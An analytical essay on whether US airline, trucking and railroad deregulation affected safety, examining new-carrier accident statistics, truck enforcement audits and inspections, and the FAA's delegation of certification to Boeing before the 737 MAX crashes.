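The loss in share value after a fatal accident is too small to justify much spending on safety. Trunk airlines had about 0.22 fatal accidents per million departures in the early years of deregulation. If each accident reduces an airline's share value by $12 million, the expected loss is less than $3 a flight, and at $100 million it is $22. A large airline with 300,000 departures a year would therefore gain only about $0.4 million to $3.3 million a year by halving its risk of a fatal accident. These figures leave out any saving on ordinary insurance premiums and managers' own wish not to kill anyone, but the gain in share value is a weak financial reason to pay for years of pilot training.

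The incentive is weaker still for trucks, because most of the people who die are not customers. The National Academies report that crashes involving tractor-trailers and similar trucks killed about 500 truck drivers and 2,800 people in other vehicles a year from 2016 to 2021. A company shipping furniture has little reason to pay extra for a driver who is less likely to hit a stranger. Lawsuits and insurance make up for some of this, but only if the trucking company has enough insurance or money to pay.

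Market pressure is also weakest on the carriers that most need it. The carriers with the thinnest profits have the most worrying safety records, and the threat of losing business next year does little to restrain a carrier that may not last until then. Every study here observed carriers that already had to meet federal safety standards. The studies therefore measured the modest effect of low profits while inspectors were at work, and the effect could be larger without them.

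Financial information can still help regulators decide which carriers to inspect. Rose suggested that the FAA use it to direct its extra enforcement effort, and GAO thought the Department of Transportation could build an early-warning system for trucking companies from financial ratios and drivers' records. The department agreed in 1991 to look for such predictors, but objected to the cost of collecting each company's mileage. Without mileage, it could not calculate accident rates to check whether the warnings were right.

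## Were newly formed carriers more dangerous?

New trucking companies had more accidents than established ones. The evidence on new airlines is mixed. In the early 1980s they had about as many accidents per flight as established airlines but a higher rate of fatal accidents, and that fatal rate is based on three crashes. Inspectors cannot use a warning system based on past finances to identify dangerous new companies, because new companies have no financial history.

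### Inexperience and cheating

Critics of deregulation expected some new carriers to be dangerous because they were inexperienced and others because they were dishonest. Savage attributes the danger from inexperience to the timing of costs. A carrier pays for equipment and training at the start, while the crashes they prevent would have happened at unpredictable times over many years. A new manager may know exactly what training costs but have little idea what a crash costs.

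A "fly-by-night" carrier, by contrast, charges the price of a safe service while knowingly providing a less safe one, and plans to leave before its reputation suffers. Economic regulation had discouraged this by keeping the same companies in business for decades, which gave them reputations to protect.

The two dangers should produce different accident records, because inexperienced carriers should become safer as they learn, but dishonest carriers have no reason to improve.

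### Three crashes and a twelvefold risk

The most alarming figures on new airlines come from Barnett and Higgins (1989), in *Airline Safety: The Last Decade*. They measured the chance that a passenger who picked a flight at random would die on it:

death risk per flight = sum over all flights of (passengers killed ÷ passengers aboard) ÷ number of flights

Rose reports that, by this measure, the risk in 1979–86 was 1 in 11.8 million on established airlines and 1 in 870,000 on a group of 19 new ones. Only three of the 19 had passenger deaths, and each of those three had one fatal accident.

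An earlier version, Higgins's MIT master's thesis (1987), also called *Airline Safety*, covers 17 new airlines and shows how so few crashes produce such a high rate.

| Crash | Passengers killed | Passengers aboard | Fraction killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Florida, January 1982 | 70 | 74 | 0.946 |
| World Airways, January 1982 | 2 | 196 | 0.010 |
| Midwest Express, September 1985 | 31 | 31 | 1.000 |
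| Total | 103 | 301 | 1.956 |

The 17 new airlines had a total of 1.956 over about 1.67 million flights, or 1 in 855,000. The established airlines had a total of 3.76 over 39.8 million flights in 1977–86, or 1 in 10.6 million. By this measure, the new airlines were about 12 times as dangerous. But Midwest Express had flown only 11,435 flights, while People Express flew more than 500,000 without a passenger death.

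Higgins checked whether bad luck could explain the gap. If the new airlines had been as safe as the established ones, they should have had 1.67 ÷ 10.6, or 0.158, major crashes. The chance of two or more is then:

1 − e^(−0.158) × (1 + 0.158) = 0.011

Luck alone would produce such a record about 1.1 percent of the time. With one fewer major crash, the same method gives a chance of about 15 percent, which is too high to count as evidence. Higgins left out an Arrow Air crash of December 1985 because the flight was a military charter. Including it would have cut the chance to about 0.1 percent.

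The size of the gap is even less certain than its existence. By my calculation, two major crashes in 1.67 million flights are consistent with a true risk from 1.5 to 45 times that of the established airlines.

Barnett and Higgins concluded that the new airlines had cut recent progress in jet safety by nearly half. That estimate seems to depend on measuring progress in flights per death, which rose from 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 7.4 million in 1979–86 for all airlines and would have reached 11.8 million without the new ones. The loss is much smaller when measured in deaths per million flights. On the same weighted basis, that rate fell from 0.40 to 0.135, and would have fallen to 0.085 without the new airlines, so passengers still got about five-sixths of the improvement they would otherwise have had.

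### Who counts as new?

Higgins counted an airline as new if it began scheduled jet service after October 1978, or if it was older but had grown at least fivefold since deregulation. Air Florida, which had flown only within its own state, met the second test by growing from 6,620 flights in 1977 to 48,318 in 1981. Southwest, which had flown only within Texas, narrowly missed the cutoff because it grew by a factor of 4.8, from 29,245 flights to 140,029.

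This matters a great deal because Southwest flew many flights and had no fatal accidents in the period. The table reworks Higgins's figures under other definitions, assuming that Southwest's traffic stayed at its 1981 level through 1986. The last column gives the chance that at least as many major crashes would have occurred if the new airlines had been as safe as the established ones.

| Airlines counted as new | Flights (millions) | Death risk per flight | Chance from luck alone |
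|---|---|---|---|
| Higgins's 17 | 1.67 | 1 in 855,000 | 1% |
| The 17 plus Southwest | 2.67 | 1 in 1.4 million | 3% |
| The 17 without Air Florida | 1.49 | 1 in 1.5 million | 13% |

All three definitions make the new airlines look worse than the established ones, but only the first two make bad luck an unlikely explanation.

Pacific Southwest Airlines, which had flown within California since 1948, is also hard to classify as new or established. It had major crashes in 1978 and 1987, just before and just after the 1979–86 study period. Counting it as new would therefore have improved the newcomers' record in that period but worsened it in a study that ran one year longer. *An Unfortunate Pattern Observed in U.S. Domestic Jet Accidents* (1991) lists both crashes under established airlines.

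World Airways was new to scheduled flights, but Oster and Zorn point out that it had long flown charters with the DC-10, the type of aircraft that crashed. Its accident is therefore poor evidence that inexperienced airlines are dangerous. World also made so few flights that two accidents gave it a rate of more than 51 per million departures in 1981–85, when the next highest rate among Rose's 35 airlines was 12.5. Rose asks whether World belongs with People Express, which was a new company, or with PSA. Most studies put all three in one group.

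### Looking at all accidents

Non-fatal accidents are more common than fatal ones, so they should give a steadier comparison, and new airlines do much better on this measure. Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler studied 25 new airlines in 1982–85 and found that being new did not help predict an airline's accident rate, partly because the rates varied so widely among the 25. New airlines also did not get significantly worse ratings in a national programme of FAA inspections.

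William Evans studied 105 airlines and found that new ones had a lower accident rate than established ones. Rose calculates from his estimates that the new airlines' rate was 44 percent of the established airlines' rate, other things equal. The result held whether or not former charter and intrastate airlines counted as new. Evans thought closer scrutiny by regulators might be the reason.

Oster and Zorn defined new airlines broadly enough to include Southwest and PSA. These airlines had 3.31 accidents per million departures in 1979–85, compared with 2.38 for the trunk airlines, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their fatal accident rate was 0.90, compared with 0.22. They had three fatal accidents, and about one would have been expected at the trunk airlines' rate.

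These rates imply that the new airlines made about 3.3 million departures, so each accident adds 0.3 per million departures to their rate. Only two of their accidents began with pilot error, so their higher rate of such accidents, 0.60 against 0.16 for the trunk airlines, is weak evidence of inexperience.

Deaths per million passengers were almost the same, at 0.42 on the new airlines and 0.38 on the trunk airlines. This differs from the twelvefold gap partly because of the broader definition and partly because of aircraft size. Barnett and Higgins give the 1979 Chicago crash and the much smaller Midwest Express crash the same weight, whereas the Chicago crash counts about eight times as much in deaths per passenger.

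New airlines could have had more fatal accidents without having more accidents overall. Many accidents are injuries to passengers who did not fasten their seatbelts in turbulence, which have little to do with an airline's experience. In Rose's study of 35 airlines, those that had flown more miles had fewer fatal accidents but not significantly fewer accidents overall. Her estimate implies that an airline with no experience would have about 1.8 times the fatal accident rate of one that had flown 2.5 billion miles. The same difference in experience was associated with 63 percent fewer reported incidents.

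This is weak evidence about new airlines, because Rose estimated a smooth effect of experience over billions of miles. A small airline might fly 50 million miles in its first year, which by her estimate would cut its fatal accident rate by about 1 percent. If airlines learn mostly in their first months, her equation would not capture that.

More years of data have not settled whether new airlines were more dangerous. Czerwinski and Barnett (2006) found that differences in death risk between airlines in rich countries are almost never statistically significant, and that crashes are too rare for even a lopsided split to be conclusive. Oster (2012) judged the effect of new airlines hard to assess but not large. New airlines were probably somewhat more likely to have a fatal crash, but nobody can say by how much, and they flew too small a share of traffic to interrupt the long decline in the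 national accident rate.

### ValuJet

By 1987 many of the first new airlines had closed or merged, and Higgins thought they might be a passing phenomenon. Others followed in the 1990s. Savage writes that the first group's safety records were similar to those of the established airlines, but that the later group's were not.

The best-known of the new carriers was ValuJet, which began flying in 1993 with two aircraft and had about 50 by 1996. On May 11, 1996, one of its DC-9s caught fire and crashed in the Everglades near Miami, killing all 110 people on board. The fire started among oxygen generators that a maintenance contractor had packed improperly and sent as cargo. The NTSB blamed the contractor, and blamed ValuJet for failing to supervise it. ValuJet had to stop flying after investigators revealed significant operating and maintenance problems. It resumed service later that year and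 took the name AirTran after a merger in 1997.

The early studies did not show this because their data ended between 1985 and 1987. Oster and Zorn had mentioned the fear that training and maintenance would not keep up with rapid growth, and ValuJet fits that description. But People Express also grew rapidly, from about 15,000 flights in 1981 to 143,000 in 1985, without a passenger death.

One crash is too few to show that the new airlines of the 1990s were dangerous as a group, just as three crashes were too few to settle the question for the 1980s. The maintenance problems are better evidence about ValuJet itself, because they concern how the airline operated every day. Inspectors can learn something from a new airline's maintenance long before it has flown enough for its accident rate to be informative.

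### The learning curve in trucking

Trucks crash often enough to make the comparison easier. Thomas Corsi and Philip Fanara compared the 1985 accident rates of trucking companies of different ages. Moses and Savage report that companies founded that year had 0.246 accidents per million miles, 47 percent more than the 0.167 for companies founded in 1980–81.

Corsi and Fanara saw a learning curve in these figures, with accident rates falling quickly as companies gained experience. But they compared different companies in a single year, so part of the fall could come from dangerous companies going out of business. Suppose one new company in five has 0.56 accidents per million miles, the rest have 0.167, and all drive the same distance. The average is 0.246. If the more dangerous companies all fail within five years, the average drops to 0.167, although no company has learned anything. Following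 the same companies from year to year would show how much of the fall was due to learning.

Teaching new companies the rules helps if they don't know them, but regulators need to find and remove any that would be unsafe even after learning them.

It is also unclear what made the new companies dangerous. Corsi and Fanara found no significant link between the companies' accidents and the kinds of safety violations that would be expected to cause them. Moses and Savage suggest that small new companies paid less and so hired worse drivers.

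Moses and Savage expected new companies' effect on national safety to be too small to detect. If new companies drove 10 percent of all truck miles and had 47 percent more accidents per mile than other companies, the national rate would be just under 5 percent higher than if all companies were equally safe. Fatal truck accidents per mile fell by about three times that much after 1978, which could easily have hidden the effect.

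Later federal studies mostly support a learning curve. According to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Study Shows Safety "Learning Curve" for New Carriers* (2000), a 1998 study found that companies with less than two years of experience had far more violations of the rules on drivers and safety management, and that violations declined steadily with experience. The 1998 study found no link between a company's age and its accident rate, but in 2000 FMCSA found that nearly half of new carriers had accident rates in the worst quarter of all carriers, compared with less than a quarter of experienced ones.

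That ranking may exaggerate the difference if the new companies were small. A company that drives 700,000 miles a year at the average rate of 0.7 accidents per million miles will have at least one accident in about 39 percent of years. One accident gives it a rate of 1.4, twice the average, so bad luck could put many small companies in the worst group. The pattern of violations doesn't have this problem, and it also suggests that new companies were less safe.

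Regulators were nevertheless watching the older companies more closely. The computer system that chose carriers for inspection needed 30 months of data on a company before it could select it, and by then a new company had passed its most dangerous period. Congress had told FMCSA in 1999 to test whether new carriers knew the safety rules, and the agency was considering extra checks during their first two years. Moses and Savage had wanted proof that special monitoring was worth its cost, because extra burdens on new companies can protect established ones from competition.

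### Companies that reopen under new names

After regulators shut them down, some trucking companies reopen under a new name and registration, often with the same owners, trucks and drivers. Regulators call them "chameleon carriers". They resemble the fly-by-night firms that critics feared in 1980, but they are escaping their government record rather than their reputation with customers. The new registration gives them a clean record, and because regulators need months of data to spot a dangerous carrier, they can operate for a while before inspectors notice.

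These companies also blur the comparison between new and established carriers. A reopened company counts as new in the statistics even though its managers may have been in trucking for years, so some of the danger attributed to inexperience may come from experienced operators with bad habits. Teaching those operators the safety rules will not help. Regulators have to match owners, addresses and vehicles across registrations, which they are still working on. In 2026 Heavy Duty Trucking reported that FMCSA's forthcoming registration system, Motus, was expected to bring "tighter fraud controls".

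## How much of the record is owed to stronger enforcement?

Stronger enforcement explains part of the improvement in truck safety after 1980, and stricter rules probably explain part of the improvement among commuter airlines. Enforcement cannot explain why the large airlines kept getting safer in the early 1980s, because the FAA was neglecting its inspections at the time.

Savage gives enforcement more credit. He argues that limits on entry to the market had worked as an unwritten safety rule, especially in trucking. When Congress opened the markets, inexperienced companies came in, some established ones failed, and the constant turnover strained inspectors. The government then had to write explicit safety rules and pay for more inspections. In his view, deregulation caused safety problems, but closer oversight can keep such problems from becoming a decline in safety.

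The timing supports the enforcement explanation better in trucking than in the other industries, because trucking's new safety laws came after deregulation. Congress gave the Federal Railroad Administration its rule-making powers ten years before the Staggers Act, and the FAA tightened its commuter rules in the same year that Congress deregulated the airlines. The railroads also increased their track spending at the same time as inspections increased, so we cannot tell from their record which did more for safety.

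### Four truck safety laws

The Surface Transportation Assistance Act of 1982 created a grant programme that pays 80 percent of what states spend on enforcing truck safety rules. State inspectors stop trucks, mostly at weigh stations, and check the brakes, lights and tires as well as the driver's licence and working hours. They can order a truck or driver off the road until the problem is fixed. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of United States Motor Carrier Safety Programs* (Moses and Savage, 1995) reports that these inspections rose from almost none in 1982 to 1.5 million in 1991. *What a Difference a Quarter-Century Makes*, a review by Freund, an engineer at the federal truck safety agency, gives a figure of nearly 3.5 million for 2008.

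The 1982 law that paid for inspectors also let longer and wider trailers onto the interstates. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that engineers had designed those highways for smaller trucks, so the change made trucks harder to handle.

The Motor Carrier Safety Act of 1984 raised fines, made states adopt compatible rules and required the federal government to inspect every interstate trucking company. The federal office in charge grew from 270 to 640 staff. It audited 26,000 companies in 1991, up from about 10,000 a year before the expansion. By early 1993 it had reached only 40 percent of companies, but those companies accounted for 78 percent of the industry's mileage.

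The Commercial Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1986 tightened licensing for truck drivers. Some states had let anyone with a car licence drive a tractor-trailer without being tested in one. Many drivers also held licences from several states and spread their traffic convictions among them, so no single state saw enough of them to take the driver off the road. Since April 1992, drivers of the heaviest trucks have needed a single commercial licence that meets national testing standards.

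The Motor Carrier Safety Improvement Act of 1999 made FMCSA a separate agency and called for closer supervision of new companies, because studies had found that they broke basic safety management rules much more often than established ones. Between 40,000 and 50,000 companies start up each year. Under rules issued in 2002, the agency monitors each new company for 18 months and can withdraw its registration if its safety management is inadequate.

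### Did trucks improve faster than cars?

Moses and Savage collected fatal accident rates for combination trucks (a tractor pulling one or more trailers) and for all other vehicles. The table shows fatal accidents per billion miles in three of the years they covered.

| Year | Combination trucks | Other vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 67.4 | 27.8 |
| 1985 | 50.3 | 20.7 |
| 1992 | 30.5 | 14.9 |

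From 1979 to 1985 the rates for trucks and for other vehicles both fell by about 4.8 percent a year. The new audits had not begun, and the government was still spending little on roadside inspections, so enforcement can't account for much of that decline. After 1985 the truck rate fell by 6.9 percent a year, while the rate for other vehicles fell by 4.6 percent.

If the fatal accident rate for trucks had fallen only as fast as the rate for other vehicles after 1985, it would have been about 36 in 1992 instead of 30.5. Something specific to trucking therefore seems to have cut fatal accidents by about 16 percent. Audits and inspections may explain the difference, but so may the commercial licence, better truck brakes and truckers' growing use of seat belts.

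Moses and Savage tried to isolate the effect of enforcement by regressing the truck accident rate on enforcement spending. One version removed the pre-1986 trend in truck accidents, and the other used the accident rate of other vehicles to account for general improvements in road safety. The first implied that enforcement had cut the 1992 rate by 8.2 percent, and the second by 12.2 percent. But any other safety measure that grew along with the spending would inflate these estimates, and states were introducing the commercial driver's licence in the same years.

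### What the audits and inspections achieved

To avoid this problem, Moses and Savage also built an estimate from the records of individual companies. They published a shorter version of the study in 1997.

An audit began with a visit of two or three hours, in which an inspector questioned managers about matters such as maintenance, hiring and drivers' hours. The agency then rated the company satisfactory, conditional or unsatisfactory. An unsatisfactory company got a much longer second visit, which could lead to fines or, in extreme cases, a ban on operating. About 2,160 companies a year failed the first visit, and 91 percent of them had a better rating by the second. Their serious accidents fell 43 percent, from 1.29 to 0.74 per million miles.

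Moses and Savage estimated that one year's audits prevented 1,500 accidents of all kinds in the following year. To add the later years, they assumed that 5 percent of the companies would close each year, that the improvement would fade by 0.7 percent a year, and that a future accident should count for 7 percent less with each year of delay:

accidents avoided = 1,500 × (r + r² + r³ + …), where r = 0.95 × 0.993 ÷ 1.07 = 0.88

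The total comes to about 11,200 accidents avoided. At an average cost to society of $118,000 each, plus a small allowance for better customer service, the benefits were $1.37 billion. That is about four times the costs of $331 million, most of which the companies spent on running more safely.

The 43 percent figure could be too high, because some companies may have been audited after an unlucky year and would have improved anyway. Moses and Savage answered that most of the worst-rated companies they examined in another study had not had a serious accident in the year before the audit, and that the agency could not fail a small company on its accident rate alone. But they had no comparison group of similar companies that were not audited. A separate calculation, based on changes in companies' answers to the audit questions, predicted a 30 percent reduction. With that figure, the benefits would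 still be nearly three times the costs.

Roadside inspections did much worse, because each repair prevents very few accidents. Their benefits were $220 million on favourable assumptions and $152 million on moderate ones, compared with costs of $175 million. Among the smallest companies, inspectors stopped about 15,000 trucks a year for bad brakes. Each would have driven about 4,500 miles in the next three months, roughly as long as a repair lasts. At 9.86 accidents per million miles, these trucks would have had about 665 accidents. If brakes cause 11 percent of accidents, the repairs prevented only 73.

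That 11 percent is disputed. Two government reports estimated that braking deficiencies could play a part in up to 35 percent of truck accidents, which would make the inspections clearly worthwhile. Moses and Savage rejected the higher figure because it included crashes they attributed to speeding or following too closely.

Enforcement can also improve companies that inspectors never visit, if managers fear being next. Moses and Savage doubted that this effect was large, and they showed why with a calculation for a badly run company that no one had yet audited. Improving at once would cost it $1,200 for each truck it owned. If it waited until an audit forced it to improve, the expected cost of the audit, inspections and later improvements was $650 plus $984 per truck. Waiting is therefore cheaper if:

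650 + 984 × trucks < 1,200 × trucks

This holds for any company with four or more trucks, and those companies drove 90 percent of the industry's miles. Moses and Savage judged that deterrence probably added about a quarter to the programmes' direct effect, and at most half. With the extra quarter included, roadside inspections were worth their cost even on moderate assumptions.

They estimated that audits and inspections together had cut truck accidents by 5 percent by 1992. The fatal accident rate of combination trucks had fallen by 39 percent since 1985, so on that estimate enforcement explains about a tenth of the decline. Their regression estimate of 12.2 percent would raise that share to only about a quarter. But Savage's argument also covers explicit rules such as the commercial licence, so he could fairly claim some of the remainder.

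Moses and Savage recommended moving money from roadside inspections to audits. In *Empirical Research on Truck Safety*, a summary of this work, Savage regrets that the government was doing the opposite.

### Better compliance without fewer crashes

Audits seem to work even though most of their questions have little to do with accidents. *The Effectiveness of Motor Carrier Safety Audits* (Moses and Savage, 1992) found that many parts of the audit had no relation to a company's safety record, yet companies that failed and were visited again improved substantially. The likely explanation is the attention itself, since an inspector who threatens and cajoles a bad company may change how its managers run it, whatever is on the form.

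Two parts of the audit did predict accidents: whether a company kept proper accident records, and whether it enforced the limits on drivers' hours. That made the hours limits a natural target for stricter enforcement. Drivers had long recorded their hours in paper logs, which were easy to falsify. The government had allowed electronic recorders since 1988, and from December 2017 it required most long-distance drivers to use an electronic logging device, which connects to the engine and records when the truck is moving.

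Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller compared small trucking companies, most of which had to install electronic logging devices, with large ones that already used them. Violations of the hours rules fell sharply at the small companies, but their crashes did not fall relative to those of the large ones. Drivers at the small companies also committed more unsafe driving violations, such as speeding, apparently to cover the same distance in fewer recorded hours.

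This result is consistent with the audit findings. Companies that voluntarily kept to the hours rules were probably well managed in other ways, and a device that enforces one rule does not improve the rest of a company's management. It also does not relieve the pressure on drivers, because most are still paid by the mile.

Rules can work better when they directly remove a cause of crashes. Since 1993, new trailers have had to carry reflective material so that motorists can see them at night. Freund reports a government evaluation that found 29 percent fewer crashes in which other vehicles hit the side or rear of a trailer, a gain that drivers have no obvious way to undo.

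The federal government's latest trucking campaign enforces a longstanding rule that truck drivers must be able to read and speak English. President Trump ordered the stricter enforcement in April 2025, and since June 2025 inspectors have taken drivers who fail the test off the road. Deaths in large-truck crashes were already falling before the campaign began, so a further fall would be weak evidence that it works. Comparing states that enforce the rule strictly with states that do not would give better evidence.

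### The FAA's thin years

The airlines are the hardest case for Savage's argument because the FAA cut back inspection as the industry grew. According to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA Airline Safety Inspections Inadequate, GAO Report Says*, the number of scheduled airlines rose from 250 in 1978 to 325 in 1985, and their fleet grew by nearly a quarter. GAO's *Aviation Safety* found that the FAA cut its inspection force by 250 between 1981 and 1983, had no standard for deciding how many inspectors it needed, and gave certifying new airlines priority over checking existing ones. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that some carriers "received virtually no inspection" in fiscal 1984.

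The Secretary of Transportation ordered an unprecedented nationwide inspection of airlines in February 1984. From 1985 the FAA set staffing standards, hired more inspectors and made existing airlines the inspectors' first priority, according to GAO. It also imposed record fines on well-known airlines. Even so, GAO told Congress in 1987 that inspections were still too few to identify every major safety problem.

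Accidents kept falling during the years when enforcement was neglected. Savage himself notes that, apart from 1985, the early 1980s were the safest period in aviation history, measured by passenger deaths. Later enforcement could not have produced that record. The large airlines may have been relying on training and maintenance habits built up before 1978, in which case thin inspections would have reduced safety only later. The fatal accident rate did rise above its trend around 1989 and 1990, then returned to it after inspections had increased, which fits this explanation but could also be chance.

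Inadequate inspections may have done more harm at smaller companies. Moses and Savage report that John Lauber, a member of the NTSB, argued that proper surveillance of pilot training might have prevented fatal accidents at Air Florida and four commuter airlines.

### Commuter airlines

The stricter commuter rules of 1978 offer better evidence for Savage's argument. The FAA raised its requirements for pilots and maintenance and, for the first time, specified the minimum equipment an aircraft needed for each flight. The passenger death rate in 1979–85 was less than half the rate in 1970–78. Rose points out that most of the decline came in accidents caused by equipment failure, pilot error and weather, which the rules addressed through maintenance, training and equipment for flying on instruments.

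Large airlines also became safer in those years, without any such change in their rules. The trunk airlines' fatal accident rate fell by 42 percent, so the commuter rules may explain only part of the commuter airlines' improvement. The causes of the accidents don't show how large that part was, because accidents that began with equipment failure, pilot error or weather fell steeply on the large airlines too.

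Rose also mentions commuter airlines that flew as part of the Allegheny system, a network tied to a large airline. Their safety record matched that of the jet airlines in 1970–80, when the commuter industry as a whole was far more dangerous. An airline could evidently fly small aircraft to small airports and still have a good record, and much depended on how it was run.

The effect of the 1997 change is harder to judge. When the FAA put most commuter airlines under the main airline rules, it also moved them into the main airlines' accident statistics. The commuter category now covers only aircraft with fewer than ten seats, which fly less than half of one percent of commercial aircraft miles, often in remote places, so the commuter accident rates before and after 1997 cover different companies. Many airlines had also replaced small piston aircraft with larger turboprops and jets, which would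 have made them safer under the old rules too.

### Telling enforcement from technology and markets

The rival explanation is that the safety record came mostly from better technology and the airlines' own incentives. Maintenance methods kept improving with experience, according to an article published by the Cato Institute. Moses and Savage likewise credit the airline record largely to 40 years of progress in aircraft and air traffic control. The large airlines' record in the early 1980s supports this view. The case for market incentives is weaker, because passengers and investors punished crashes only mildly.

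Technology and regulation also overlap. A 1971 federal rule required truck brakes that would not lock and cause a skid, but an appeals court struck down that requirement in 1978 after a truck maker and two trade associations sued. Antilock brakes were not required on new tractors until March 1997. A study that credits antilock brakes to technology alone would miss regulation's role in spreading them.

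The truck audits could have settled much of the dispute at little expense. Inspectors had so little time that a company that failed its first audit might wait years for a second. If the agency had randomly chosen 1,000 of 2,000 failing companies to revisit first, it could have compared the two groups after a year. At the rates Moses and Savage report, the 1,000 companies still waiting would have had about 330 serious accidents and the 1,000 revisited ones about 190. Chance would rarely produce a gap that wide, and bad luck before the audit would have affected both groups equally.

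Roadside inspections would need a different test, because they are supposed to influence every truck on the road. The federal grants reached 48 states. Researchers could compare truck accident rates in states that expanded inspections early and states that expanded them later, using car accidents to account for changes in weather, roads and drinking. Airline accidents are too rare for such comparisons, so researchers would have to rely on inspectors' findings and reported incidents.

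At the 1987 conference organised by Moses and Savage, Ezra Hauer, a road safety researcher at the University of Toronto, said that agencies should not evaluate their own safety programmes. An agency that depends on Congress for its inspection budget has a reason to find that inspections work.

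## What happened when safety oversight itself was loosened?

Loosening safety oversight has sometimes caused deaths and sometimes made no measurable difference. The three Acts of 1978 to 1980 can't show its effect, because Congress left the safety rules in place. Better evidence comes from cases in which officials handed safety checks to companies or decided to do without a rule. We know about most of these cases because something went wrong, so they help explain how looser oversight fails but are poor evidence of how often it fails.

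### How Boeing's employees came to approve Boeing's aircraft

Elias (2021) explained to Congress in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* that a new airliner needs three approvals. A type certificate approves the design, a production certificate allows a factory to build it, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that each finished aircraft matches the approved design. The FAA is responsible for all three, but it can delegate checks to a manufacturer's own staff, known as designees, who stay on the company's payroll.

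Some form of delegation has existed since the 1920s, according to *FAA Aviation Certification*, the FAA deputy administrator's testimony to Congress (Elwell, 2019). The FAA widened it in 2005 by creating the Organization Designation Authorization, under which it authorises a whole company to run its own unit of designees. More companies could qualify than before, and their designees could do more kinds of work. The Department of Transportation's inspector general soon warned that the FAA had much less say over who those designees were.

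By 2018, four US manufacturers were approving about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft. Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting administrator, said that this work was mostly routine analysis and testing, and that the FAA still chose the standards and made the final decisions. In October 2018 Congress told the agency to delegate more. The first 737 MAX crash came 24 days after that law took effect, but the law did not contribute to it, because the FAA had certified the aircraft in March 2017.

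### The 737 MAX

Boeing built the MAX to compete with a new Airbus model. The MAX's larger engines made it handle differently in some situations, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one.

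On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia while the pilots fought to keep the nose up. All 189 people on board died. The aircraft had the same fault a day earlier, but that crew survived because a third pilot riding in the cockpit told them to cut power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving. On March 10, 2019, another false sensor reading brought down an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, killing 157 people.

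*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), based on an 18-month investigation by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff, concluded that the FAA had delegated too much. The FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013, and 79 of 91 by November 2016. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 employees, including 24 engineers, for some 1,500 designees, or more than 60 designees per engineer. The engineers also had their own certification work.

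The designees had divided loyalties. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of them said they had experienced "undue pressure". The committee found several cases in which designees had not passed safety information to the FAA, because no rule required them to. In one simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS fault and judged the result catastrophic. The FAA, meanwhile, assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the fault and use a standard drill.

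The FAA already had reason to distrust the arrangement. In 2015 it settled 13 enforcement cases against Boeing and required the two people who ran Boeing's unit of designees to stop advocating for the company. Boeing paid $12 million and would owe up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement. By comparison, its gross profit in 2018 was nearly $20 billion.

### Was delegation to blame?

In the Department of Transportation's *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), five aviation experts appointed by the Secretary of Transportation defended the delegation system. They pointed out that the FAA had kept responsibility for the flight control system, including MCAS, for several years and delegated it only late in the process, and that FAA test pilots had flown with MCAS. They concluded that both the FAA and Boeing had followed the rules, and they warned against dismantling delegation.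 Because their task was to improve the process rather than find fault, they had less reason than the House staff to look for misconduct.

The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General reached a conclusion between the two. It agreed that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash and that Boeing's designees were not independent enough.

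I think these findings suggest that the main problem was the FAA's lack of information. The FAA kept responsibility for approving MCAS for years and still misunderstood it, so delegating fewer tasks would not have been enough. But delegation made the misunderstanding harder to correct, because the people who knew most about the software worked for Boeing and had no duty to volunteer bad news. A larger FAA office might have asked better questions.

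Some of the failures had nothing to do with delegation, since an agency can defer to a company even when it performs every check itself. The House staff found that senior FAA managers had overruled the agency's experts in Boeing's favour, once over the MAX's rudder cables and once over lightning protection on the 787. After the crashes, according to Republican-led staff at the Senate Commerce Committee, Boeing improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

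The safety record of US airlines, which delegation's defenders also cite, is a poor measure of how well the FAA certifies aircraft that fly all over the world. Elwell told Congress in September 2019 that only one passenger had died on a US airline in ten years and more than 90 million flights. That record is remarkable, and delegation widened during those years, but it excludes all 346 people who died in the two MAX crashes because both airlines were foreign.

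The Special Committee's own figures have a different weakness. They show passenger deaths falling from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in 1996 to 0.6 in 2019, but 1996 was an unusually bad year, when ValuJet and TWA crashes about two months apart killed 340 people.

The practical argument for delegation is stronger. Elwell said that the FAA would need 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion a year to do all the designees' work itself, according to Intelligent Aerospace's *FAA defends its reliance on aircraft makers to certify jets* (2019). That makes ending delegation unrealistic, but it doesn't rule out better supervision. At the same cost of $180,000 per employee, doubling the 45-person office that oversaw Boeing would have cost about $8 million a year.

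The House staff examined only Boeing, although 79 organisations held this kind of authority in 2019. If most of the others used it without trouble, the MAX is evidence about one company with great influence over its regulator and a strong commercial reason to hurry. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) draws a broader lesson, citing the crashes as an example of the limits of mixing public and private regulation, while proposing a different version of that mix for AI.

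### Taking authority back, then returning it

Congress tightened oversight in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which made it illegal to put undue pressure on designees and required manufacturers to adopt formal systems for managing safety risks. Elias notes that it also repealed two parts of the 2018 law that had pushed the FAA to use delegation fully. The FAA must now audit each manufacturer's unit at least every seven years and assign its own safety advisers to designees at certain companies, according to a summary by the House Transportation Committee (2020). But Congress kept the basic system of delegation, as the Eno Center for Transportation's *Year-End Funding Bill Creates New Requirements for Aircraft Certification* explains.

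On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Nobody died. The NTSB found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel during a repair and put it back without the four bolts that held it in place.

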